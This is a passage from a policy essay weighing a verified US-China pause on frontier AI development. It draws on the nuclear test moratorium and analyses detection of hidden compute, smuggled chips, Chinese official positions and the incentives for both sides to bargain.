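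The three governments never agreed on how to check a permanent ban. In 1958, experts from both sides designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts, but data from American underground tests soon suggested that it would often fail to tell explosions from earthquakes. An American physicist then calculated that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a huge cavern. By 1960, the United States wanted about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which would accept three.

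In the worked example's terms, *u* was high for small underground explosions. Yet no good evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union secretly tested a bomb during those years. American scientists did run secret experiments that produced tiny nuclear reactions, which Eisenhower's government did not count as weapons tests. An AI pause would raise similar questions, such as whether a small training run that tries out a new method counts as work on the next frontier model.

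France, which had made no promise to stop testing, complicated matters by testing its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union complained that because France was an American ally, the West could continue testing while Moscow waited. If America and China paused AI development, each would have the same worry about developers in countries friendly to the other.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, announcing at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploding the first bomb on 1 September. It conducted more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. President Kennedy said that the Soviets had been secretly preparing for months while their diplomats were still negotiating. America was much less ready. It resumed underground tests within two weeks, but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost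 eight months after the Soviets.

The worked example leaves out this kind of failure because it assumes that both sides go back to racing on equal terms when a pause ends. The moratorium covered only the explosions, so the Soviet Union could prepare to test without breaking any rule, and it started again with an advantage. A country that paused large training runs could likewise stockpile chips, collect data and design its next model, then restart at a time of its choosing. If 40% of cheating still went uncaught but discovering it left us with 0.5 instead of 1, the highest acceptable chance of cheating would fall from 0.83 to 0.74 where halting alone is worth 0, and from 0.45 to 0.43 where it is worth −5. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring several months' notice before anyone resumed and by letting both sides keep their research teams together.

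Eight months did America little lasting harm, because it already had enough weapons to deter an attack. Critics of an AI pause could fairly reply that eight months is longer than America's whole lead in AI, and that AI which speeds up its own development could turn a short delay into a long one. They could add that a nuclear test is a single event that foreign seismometers can detect, while a training run produces no seismic signal.

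In March 1962, Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The treaty he signed the following year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

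## Whether cheating would be caught in time

An AI pause would have to cover work that people do indoors on computers, which is much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. One version of the lose-to-China objection therefore still applies after China signs a treaty, because China could carry on in secret while America stops, and take the lead before America finds out. China would have the same worry about America, with some reason, because America has far more chips to hide.

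In the payoff example, cheating was either caught or missed, but when it is caught also matters. The honest side would lose very little if it discovered a secret project after two months, but discovering it after two years might be no better than never discovering it.

### How long a secret project would need

Suppose America is *L* months ahead when both countries stop. A secret Chinese project then advances at a fraction *s* of normal speed, and *T* months pass before America finds it and responds. The lead that remains is

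*L* − *sT*.

The lead is gone when *T* reaches *L*/*s*. If America starts three months ahead, as Raschka's comparison of public models suggests, a project running at a quarter of normal speed needs 12 months to erase the lead. During a unilateral pause, a rival can work openly at full speed, so *s* is 1 and the lead lasts three months.

The table gives the number of months for other speeds. The last column uses the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that Chinese models have historically been about eight months behind.

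| Speed of the secret project (*s*) | Months to erase a 3-month lead | Months to erase an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |

Someone who is sure that China would cheat from the first day should still prefer a verified pause to a unilateral one, because having to hide its work would slow China down. But they may prefer no pause at all unless *T* is likely to be well below the figures in the table.

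*T* includes the time it takes to respond to cheating as well as to discover it. If inspectors find a secret project after six months, the two governments argue about the evidence for two more, and American companies then need another two to restart their largest training runs, *T* is 10 months. By then, America's three-month lead has shrunk to two weeks if the secret project ran at a quarter of normal speed, and America is two months behind if it ran at half speed.

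People who fear uncontrolled AI more than a Chinese lead need a slightly different calculation. If AI becomes dangerous *D* months of normal progress beyond the American frontier, the secret project reaches that point after (*L* + *D*)/*s* months. With a three-month lead, a project running at a quarter of normal speed and *D* equal to 2, that takes 20 months. People with this concern therefore have longer to catch a cheater than those who only want America to stay ahead, unless the pause begins when AI is already about to become dangerous.

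### The draft agreement

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows what inspectors would look for. Its main rule limits how much computation a developer can use to train a model. Computation is counted in simple arithmetic operations, and the total is a rough measure of the model's scale. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and let anyone carry out smaller ones.

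These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and better methods keep making models of a given scale more capable.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and intelligence. Owners would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

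An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip achieved half of that in practice, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but only two weeks to reach 10²². Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a medium-sized run without approval, but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

New chips are easier to track. Scher estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. According to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters, US officials have already tried a cruder method, hiding trackers in shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China.

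Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored chips. They would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. For medium-sized training runs, they would also check that developers used only approved methods. The draft restricts both training frontier models and research into better ways to train them, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

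A government that suspected a secret site could ask for an inspection. If members found a violation, they could respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and, in a serious case, act to disrupt the project. MIRI does not say how quickly they would take each step, and every month of delay adds to *T*.

Under the draft, a government could also cheat openly. The monitored chips would still exist, so it could expel the inspectors and start a large training run almost immediately. MIRI considered having countries dismantle their chips and chip factories, which might take a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI. MIRI also admits that the agreement would give up America's technological lead and that inspections might expose sensitive information.

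### Checking known data centres

The simplest way to check a known laboratory is to put people inside it. AI Frontiers proposes that American and Chinese inspectors get read-only access to each company's messages, code and records of experiments. Such inspections require no new technology. Most AI companies already keep detailed logs, and many record what employees type. Inspectors could use AI to search this material for suspicious work.

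But the inspectors would see many trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that spies can already steal most of them, which is probably true of spies working for a determined government. Still, a Chinese inspector who could read an American company's code every day would learn more, and sooner, than a spy with occasional access. Such leaks would reduce *L* even if nobody broke the agreement.

Engineers are therefore working on ways to check what chips are doing without revealing how a company builds its models. IFP describes meters that record a data centre's power use, which could indicate whether it is training a model, and secure mechanisms inside chips that report how owners use the chips. Inspectors could also re-run a small sample of a company's computations to see whether the results match what it declared. A more speculative proposal is for a trusted AI system to read the company's secret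 data, report only whether it found a violation, and then have its memory wiped.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fitting devices to every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The devices would store only a short code computed from the data. An auditor could later pick a code, ask the company for the original data and check it in a secure facility. If the company supplied different data, its code wouldn't match the stored one. The aim is to stop anyone from secretly training a model inside and sending it out through the cables.

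These methods aren't ready for use between hostile governments. IFP counts barely 50 people working on the technical side worldwide. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two early trials. In one, Amodo is testing network devices and re-computation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. In the other, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a cluster where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

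Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that monitoring technology that would let each country see what the other's data centres were doing will take one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this appears possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. Until then, each country could send inspectors to the other, if both governments would accept them.

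*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a cheaper stopgap, which is to change existing data centres so that training becomes impractical but other uses remain possible, for example by wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Making such changes might take about a year. The author guesses that developers would need at least another year to find training methods that got around them, assuming AI does not greatly speed up the search.

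The table compares the main methods, including those for finding sites that a country has not declared.

| Method | What it can observe | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, mainly from their cooling equipment; not what the chips are doing | Yes |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use, and roughly how much computation it could support | Yes, but power companies must share their records |
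| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Partly; few factories to watch, but smuggling is common |
| Informants, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and forbidden research | Yes, but results are unpredictable |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | Training runs, code and experiments at known companies | Governments could start now; no agreement exists |
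| Meters and network devices in data centres | Whether chips are training a model, and a record of data sent in and out | Early trials |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether a company's declared computations match what it ran | Early trials |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Detailed reports of how owners use each chip | Partly; not secure against a government that owns the chips |

Better tools may not end the argument about whether the checks are good enough. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. For example, AI that is better at spotting violations is also better at working out secrets that inspectors are not supposed to learn. Opponents of the agreement could then use any remaining uncertainty to demand more checks.

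Daley describes a treaty in which both countries declare large training runs in advance. He thinks both could want it if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. Many people who raise the lead objection do expect that, so they would demand much stronger proof of compliance than Daley's treaty could offer.

### Finding hidden ones

Inspectors and meters can't catch cheating at a site that nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre would have to be to escape notice. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a supermarket's or a hotel's.

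Those results are for sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think others could not rule out a secret government site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They base the 10-megawatt figure on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Ownership records help put an upper limit on how many chips could be missing. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI has located sites that hold only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts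 could add up to a lot of computing power.

The next table shows why the number matters, giving the time a hidden project would need for a single training run at two sizes. The first is the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The second is 10²⁷, which is the limit in two other proposals and closer to the scale of frontier models. The times are again based on each chip achieving half its top speed, and they exclude the many experiments that developers run first.

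| Hidden H100s | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 1,150,000 | 29 minutes | 20 days |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could break MIRI's limit within a month. But it would take decades to train a frontier-scale model, so it would not threaten America's lead. A project with 100,000 chips might train one within a year, and a project with a million could move almost as fast as an open competitor.

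According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that America and China could jointly locate 98.5% of the chips, because manufacturers keep customer records and the largest sites are easy to see. Even if China hid the other 1.5% and used it only for dangerous research, the project thinks China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

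The formula gives a similar result if we crudely assume that a project's speed is proportional to its share of the chips. In that case *s* would be 0.015, and erasing a three-month lead would take 200 months, or nearly 17 years. A real secret project would probably be faster, because it could use all its chips for research, while companies use many of theirs to serve customers.

A secret project with a small share of the chips could still have a large number of them. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for such a project, before accounting for the chance of detection. That is more than the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI currently attributes to China. A project of that size would be slow only by the standards of that time, when the AI Futures Project expects there to be far more chips than today.

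### What the smuggled chips show

The best evidence that chips can go missing comes from American export controls. In December 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.15 million. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the true figure in H100-equivalents is probably higher.

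*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relies partly on public trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers than Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships the goods to, while China lists the country that made them, so a server that reaches China through Malaysia, for example, counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Some of this trade is in ordinary servers that America does not restrict. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI hardware would explain.

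This is a serious problem for a verified pause. When a treaty took effect, there would already be a large stock of chips in China that American companies did not knowingly sell there, and the buyers would have strong reasons to hide them. The chips got there even though America was trying to stop the trade.

The smuggling also shows how hard it is to hide a million chips completely. Outsiders detected them from China's own customs figures. A government planning to break a treaty could stop publishing those figures, but that would be suspicious. It would also need more than 100 sites to keep each one near the size at which satellites start to miss them. Each site would need staff, electricity and repairs, and would give someone another chance to report it. Training a single model across so many sites would also be slower.

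The smugglers also didn't have to hide anything from Beijing. Buyers who evaded American law may have put their chips in ordinary Chinese data centres, and China could declare those chips when it joined an agreement. The 1.5 gigawatts therefore measures how badly export controls have leaked, and is only a rough guide to how many chips China could hide from inspectors. However, if those chips stayed outside the agreement, *s* could be close to 1, and the lead could disappear in a few months.

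Researchers have studied how large a hidden site could be much more than how soon anyone would find it. Koopmanschap and Barten set out which sites are detectable, but they do not estimate how many months discovery would take or discuss what governments would do next, so *T* is a guess. A spy or a whistleblower might expose a large project in weeks, while a small one might stay hidden for years. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to start mapping foreign AI chips now, because an agreement that came before the new monitoring technology would depend heavily on those agencies.

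### Research that leaves little trace

Discovering a better way to train a model is harder to detect than running hidden chips, because the chips use electricity and the discovery leaves nothing for a satellite to see. MIRI cites an estimate that such improvements reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a project that once needed 10,000 chips would need only about 1,100 after two years, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

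Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress. A secret Chinese discovery of that size during a pause could outweigh a three-month American lead. China could wait to use it until it had openly left the agreement, then apply it on all the chips that inspectors had been watching.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. MIRI thinks governments could enforce the restriction because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, intelligence agencies could watch for suspicious job changes, and whistleblowers could report secret work. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, still calls this one of its weak points. A scientist can develop an idea with small experiments that the agreement permits, and an interviewer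 may have no way of knowing.

AI that can do research would make cheating harder to catch in time. A secret project must normally recruit experts, and they might talk or others might notice their absence. With good enough AI, it would need fewer of them. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days of work, two human researchers improved performance by 23%, and Anthropic's models improved it by 97%. If AI can make similar advances in training methods, a small hidden team could work much faster than a team of its size normally would.

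A secret project would then speed up over time. Suppose that *s* starts at 0.25 and, for illustration, doubles every six months. The project would erase a three-month lead in about seven and a half months, compared with 12 months at a constant speed. The speed-up might be smaller, because a project with few chips could run only a limited number of experiments, however good its AI was at suggesting them.

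Such a project could also begin with help from the best existing models, since the draft would let people keep using them, including for programming. MIRI designed its checks to stop developers from training more capable AI. It warns that a model that can do much of AI research itself would also require controls on use, which would be more invasive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a pause that began now would probably need these controls from the start. Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden AI research from the ordinary programming that millions of people do with the same models.

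## Whether China would agree, and on what terms

Inspectors can catch cheating in China only if Beijing agrees to a pause. Whether it would agree is hard to judge because America has never publicly offered it one. The evidence consists mostly of speeches, a few modest agreements, and what Chinese companies say they want to build.

### Official warnings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt, so it has an interest in showing that China might join one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects friendly statements by Chinese officials and scientists. The most senior speaker is President Xi Jinping, who said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under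 human control.

Other officials have made similar remarks. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

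Zhang came closest to describing a pause, but his stop button could also mean switching off one misbehaving system. Ding's complaint about competition is a better argument for mutual restraint. But he wanted the United Nations at the centre of any rules, as Chinese officials usually do. A treaty that began with only America and China would differ from that. None of the officials in the collection offered to stop or slow development, even if America did the same.

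Chinese scientists go much further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. In April 2026 he told a panel with Senator Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, another prominent computer scientist, has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. Both men help lead China's AI safety institute, which opened in June 2025, so if Beijing ever negotiated a pause, it would have experts who take the danger seriously. But prominent American scientists also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the US government did not impose one.

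MIRI also left out a relevant part of Xi's July speech. He compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. The next day, a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), said that development needs speed and that steadiness is its foundation, because a horse without reins may turn wild. Xi wants both speed and steadiness, and a pause would require him to give up some of the speed.

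### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect. It might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

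*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently did not think it was a mistake. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

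Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines that nobody may cross, but also wants industry to have reasonable room to experiment and each country to choose how to regulate. Qing Yuan does not call for anyone to slow down, and recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. China has already begun some of this work. In July, Xi promised to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries.

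A pause on frontier AI is one of the most sensitive subjects the two governments could discuss, so under this plan it would come near the end. Qing Yuan concedes that negotiating a single global technical standard often takes years. If AI can design its own successors within two years, as Anthropic warned might happen, the two countries could need an agreement on frontier AI while they are still working on early subjects such as weather forecasts.

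The red lines are more promising. A conditional pause like Wagman's would let Chinese industry keep experimenting until an agreed warning sign appeared. An official who accepted everything in the essay would probably reject an immediate halt, but could accept a conditional pause without contradicting the essay.

### Growth and self-improving AI

Some leading Chinese developers are openly trying to build AI that improves itself, which is the capability many pause advocates fear most. Jacquesthibs reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that the chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

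These remarks show what the companies will do if nobody stops them. They are weaker evidence of what the companies would do under an agreement, because some leaders of American companies pursuing the same goal have still asked for a slowdown. The decision would also belong to Beijing, which has a lot of power over its technology companies.

A more important difference may be in what the Chinese companies expect. Jacquesthibs has the impression that they increasingly believe in human-level AI, but not in superintelligence. Someone with that view would see less need for a pause, since human-level AI seems easier to control, and would expect to gain less from winning the race. They would be less tempted to race for superintelligence in secret, but would also see less point in a treaty against it.

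The Chinese government's interest in economic growth is another reason to expect a refusal, though a weaker one than it first appears. Xinhua's commentary describes smart devices reaching ordinary households and AI moving from the digital world into the physical one. Much of that growth would come from using AI, and people could keep using existing models during a pause. China would lose the extra growth from better models, but so would America. A treaty that also restricted chipmaking would be much harder for Beijing to accept, because it would hold back an industry China is still trying to build.

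Several outside observers doubt that Beijing wants a large agreement. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes a government building its long-term position instead of seeking breakthroughs with Trump. García Herrero concludes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that neither China nor the United States intends to slow down.

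García Herrero also notes that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects in the United States, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, and that roughly two-thirds of Americans now oppose building data centres. If Chinese leaders expect American voters to slow America down anyway, they have less reason to give up anything for a joint pause.

### What the two governments have agreed

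Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. AI was on the agenda in May, but the main subjects were trade, Taiwan and Iran. By September, fear of a catastrophe had moved AI to the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing frontier AI development directly, beginning by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

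Most forecasts were less hopeful. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on AI's worst risks was possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement of any kind.

The September summit in Washington produced roughly what Campbell described. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts told the broadcaster that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

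The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred word for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. The difference does no harm here, but a pause treaty would have to define superintelligence much more carefully, because the definition would determine what each country had to stop.

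Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report through the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. Little had changed seven weeks later. On 17 November, the next round of talks was still due that month, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

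Describing the American plans a week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. In the same speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the countries would go on competing. According to the newspaper, when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

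Trump sounded more willing after he met Xi in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Xi made a similar military promise to President Biden in November 2024, when both agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. So China has now accepted limits on the military use of AI with two very different American presidents, which is modestly encouraging.

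None of this limits AI development. China and America could both keep every promise they made in 2026 and still train much larger models, or let AI take over AI research. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Neither country joined September's call for binding safety measures.

The agreements might still make a later pause easier, because experts who had spent a year comparing safety tests would be more likely to agree on what counts as a dangerous result. China publicly welcomed the talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But talks require very little of China, so its willingness to hold them is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors or stop work at its best laboratories.

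### Why Beijing might distrust an American offer

The lose-to-China objection also applies in reverse, since America could secretly continue while China stops. Trump's claim that whoever masters AI first wins gives Beijing more reason to worry about this.

Qing Yuan complains that "certain countries" treat AI as a weapon in a wider contest. The essay accuses them of imposing repeated export controls, forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and placing their own security above everyone else's. It does not name America, but no other country fits the description nearly as well. Qing Yuan blames this behaviour for falling trust between the great powers and for holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

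The party journal's complaint shows what an American offer would have to overcome, even though the journal has obvious reasons to blame the other side and China would also like the chip controls lifted for commercial reasons. Fudan University's analysts were similarly suspicious of Anthropic's June proposal for a joint pause.

Some Chinese officials or experts may see arms control itself as a trap. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

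This is a poor historical argument, since the Soviet Union's economic and political problems would have existed without any treaty. One remark from an unnamed person is also weak evidence of government policy. But it suggests that the nuclear precedent, which American advocates often find reassuring, may worry officials in Beijing. They could reasonably remember the Soviet Union as the weaker power that signed agreements with America and later collapsed.

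### The problem of second place

A pause that stopped both countries where they are would leave America ahead. Salib and Goldstein think China would refuse to stay second permanently, so they conclude that America must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

Such a threat could persuade China to pause by lowering its chance of taking the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that taking the lead would be worth 10 to China, compared with staying second. A pause that kept China second would be worth 2, because it would reduce the danger from uncontrolled AI. If China has a 30% chance of taking the lead by racing, racing is worth 3 on average, so it should refuse the pause. If America could cut that chance to 15%, racing would be worth only 1.5, and China would do better to sign.

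America could most directly lower China's chances of winning the AI race by restricting China's compute. It could stop more chips from reaching China, press its allies to withhold chipmaking machines, and prevent Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. It could also make it harder for them to distill American models. Huawei makes few chips compared with Nvidia, which suggests that the compute restrictions could hurt China. But the restricted chips already in China would weaken their effect, as would the growth of China's own chip industry.

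The threat has to be conditional to work as a bargain, because signing would not spare China any restrictions that America would impose anyway. America would have to tell Beijing which restrictions it would impose or keep if there was no deal, and which it would drop if China joined a verified pause. It would also need to be able to restore the dropped restrictions quickly if China left the pause.

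If America dropped its chip restrictions, China could restart training from a stronger position when the pause ended. China could use the additional chips to run existing models during the pause, and inspectors could check that it was not training new ones. But it would still own the chips afterwards. America could reduce this risk by offering something less valuable, such as a promise not to tighten the restrictions further, but China would then have less reason to accept.

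China must also believe that America would keep its side of the agreement. Suppose that if America cheats, China stays second and gets none of the safety benefit, so signing is worth 0 to China. The table gives the lowest probability of American compliance, as China estimates it, at which China should sign. The last column is for a better offer, worth 4 to China, which would let it catch up with America.

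| China's chance of taking the lead by racing | Average value of racing | Trust needed if China stays second | Trust needed if China can draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 75% | 38% |
| 30% | 3 | No level is enough | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | No level is enough | No level is enough |

Throttling moves China up the table, and better terms move it to the right. Evidence that AI is dangerous would help too. If Chinese leaders took the *Qiushi* warning seriously enough to value a pause at 5, China should sign even with a 30% chance of taking the lead, provided it trusted America at least 60%. Inspections would help by raising trust, so American critics who want strict verification of China should expect China to want the same in America.

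Salib and Goldstein's claim is about *permanent* second place, so better terms are possible. China might accept staying behind for a year if it could then resume development, particularly if it could keep improving its chips in the meantime. Or negotiators could set the treaty's threshold at the level of the best American model, which would let China catch up, perhaps in about three months.

Many people who raise the lead objection would dislike that deal, because the terms most likely to attract China would give up the most of America's lead. Chhabra's worry about China's industrial strength would be a reason to oppose even a deal that left the two countries level in AI.

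A deal that preserved the current gap would suit those critics better, but it would require more pressure on China, which has its own risks. In the table, throttling makes signing look better by making the alternative worse. A government facing that choice might look for a third option, and Bauschard warns that Beijing might attack Taiwan if it feared permanent American dominance.

### Whether tighter chip controls help

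The tighter chip controls that America introduced in November 2026 could make a deal either more likely or less likely. They lower China's chance of winning the race, which makes a pause more attractive to Beijing. But if Beijing sees them as further proof that America wants to hold China back, it will also have less trust that America would honour an agreement.

The two effects can offset each other. Suppose the controls cut China's chance of taking the lead from 20% to 15%. In the example where China stays second, the trust it needs falls from 100% to 75%. If its actual trust falls from 80% to 70% at the same time, China is closer to signing than before but still refuses.

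Nobody can measure these quantities, but there is some evidence for both effects. Qing Yuan blames export controls for the loss of trust. But American chip controls had been in force for years when China agreed to the September dialogue, so the controls don't prevent all cooperation. A pause would require much more trust than a dialogue, which China can leave at any time without having lost anything.

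How America explains the controls may matter as much as how tight they are. Amodei wants to keep them during negotiations, which still allows their use as leverage. But if America means to keep them whatever China agrees to, they can slow China down without giving it any reason to stop. Beijing could then reasonably conclude that America intends to keep it behind with or without a pause. To bargain with the controls, Washington would have to state publicly which ones it would lift and what China would have to stop in return.

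## Whether campaigning for a joint pause could produce a one-sided one

A joint pause needs the consent of both the US and Chinese governments, but American campaigners can put real pressure only on their own. Congress can bind OpenAI and Anthropic but has no power over DeepSeek. Some critics therefore expect a successful campaign for a worldwide halt to produce only an American one, and they judge the campaign by that likely result rather than by what its supporters ask for.

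A campaigner can sincerely want China to stop too and still help pass a law that leaves China out, so the fact that advocates never wanted America to stop alone doesn't answer these critics.

### From a global pause to a partial one

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said in 2023 that he would like the whole world to stop developing more capable AI, better chips and better training methods. But he feared that campaigning for this might produce a partial pause instead. Some countries might stop while others continued, and many researchers would move to those that continued. Or governments might ban large training runs but let developers keep improving their methods and buying chips, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. A badly written law might rely on companies' honesty, so that the most cautious people would leave AI development and the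 least cautious would race ahead.

Karnofsky, however, thought a one-sided pause would probably be good if Congress banned training runs larger than the biggest of the day, with broad public support. He thought so even without any sign of international enforcement, because the ban would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

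He preferred to ask companies to promise to stop if their models became dangerous before the companies had adequate safeguards. He hoped that even people who doubted the danger would support such promises. But Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so people who support company promises can be disappointed too.

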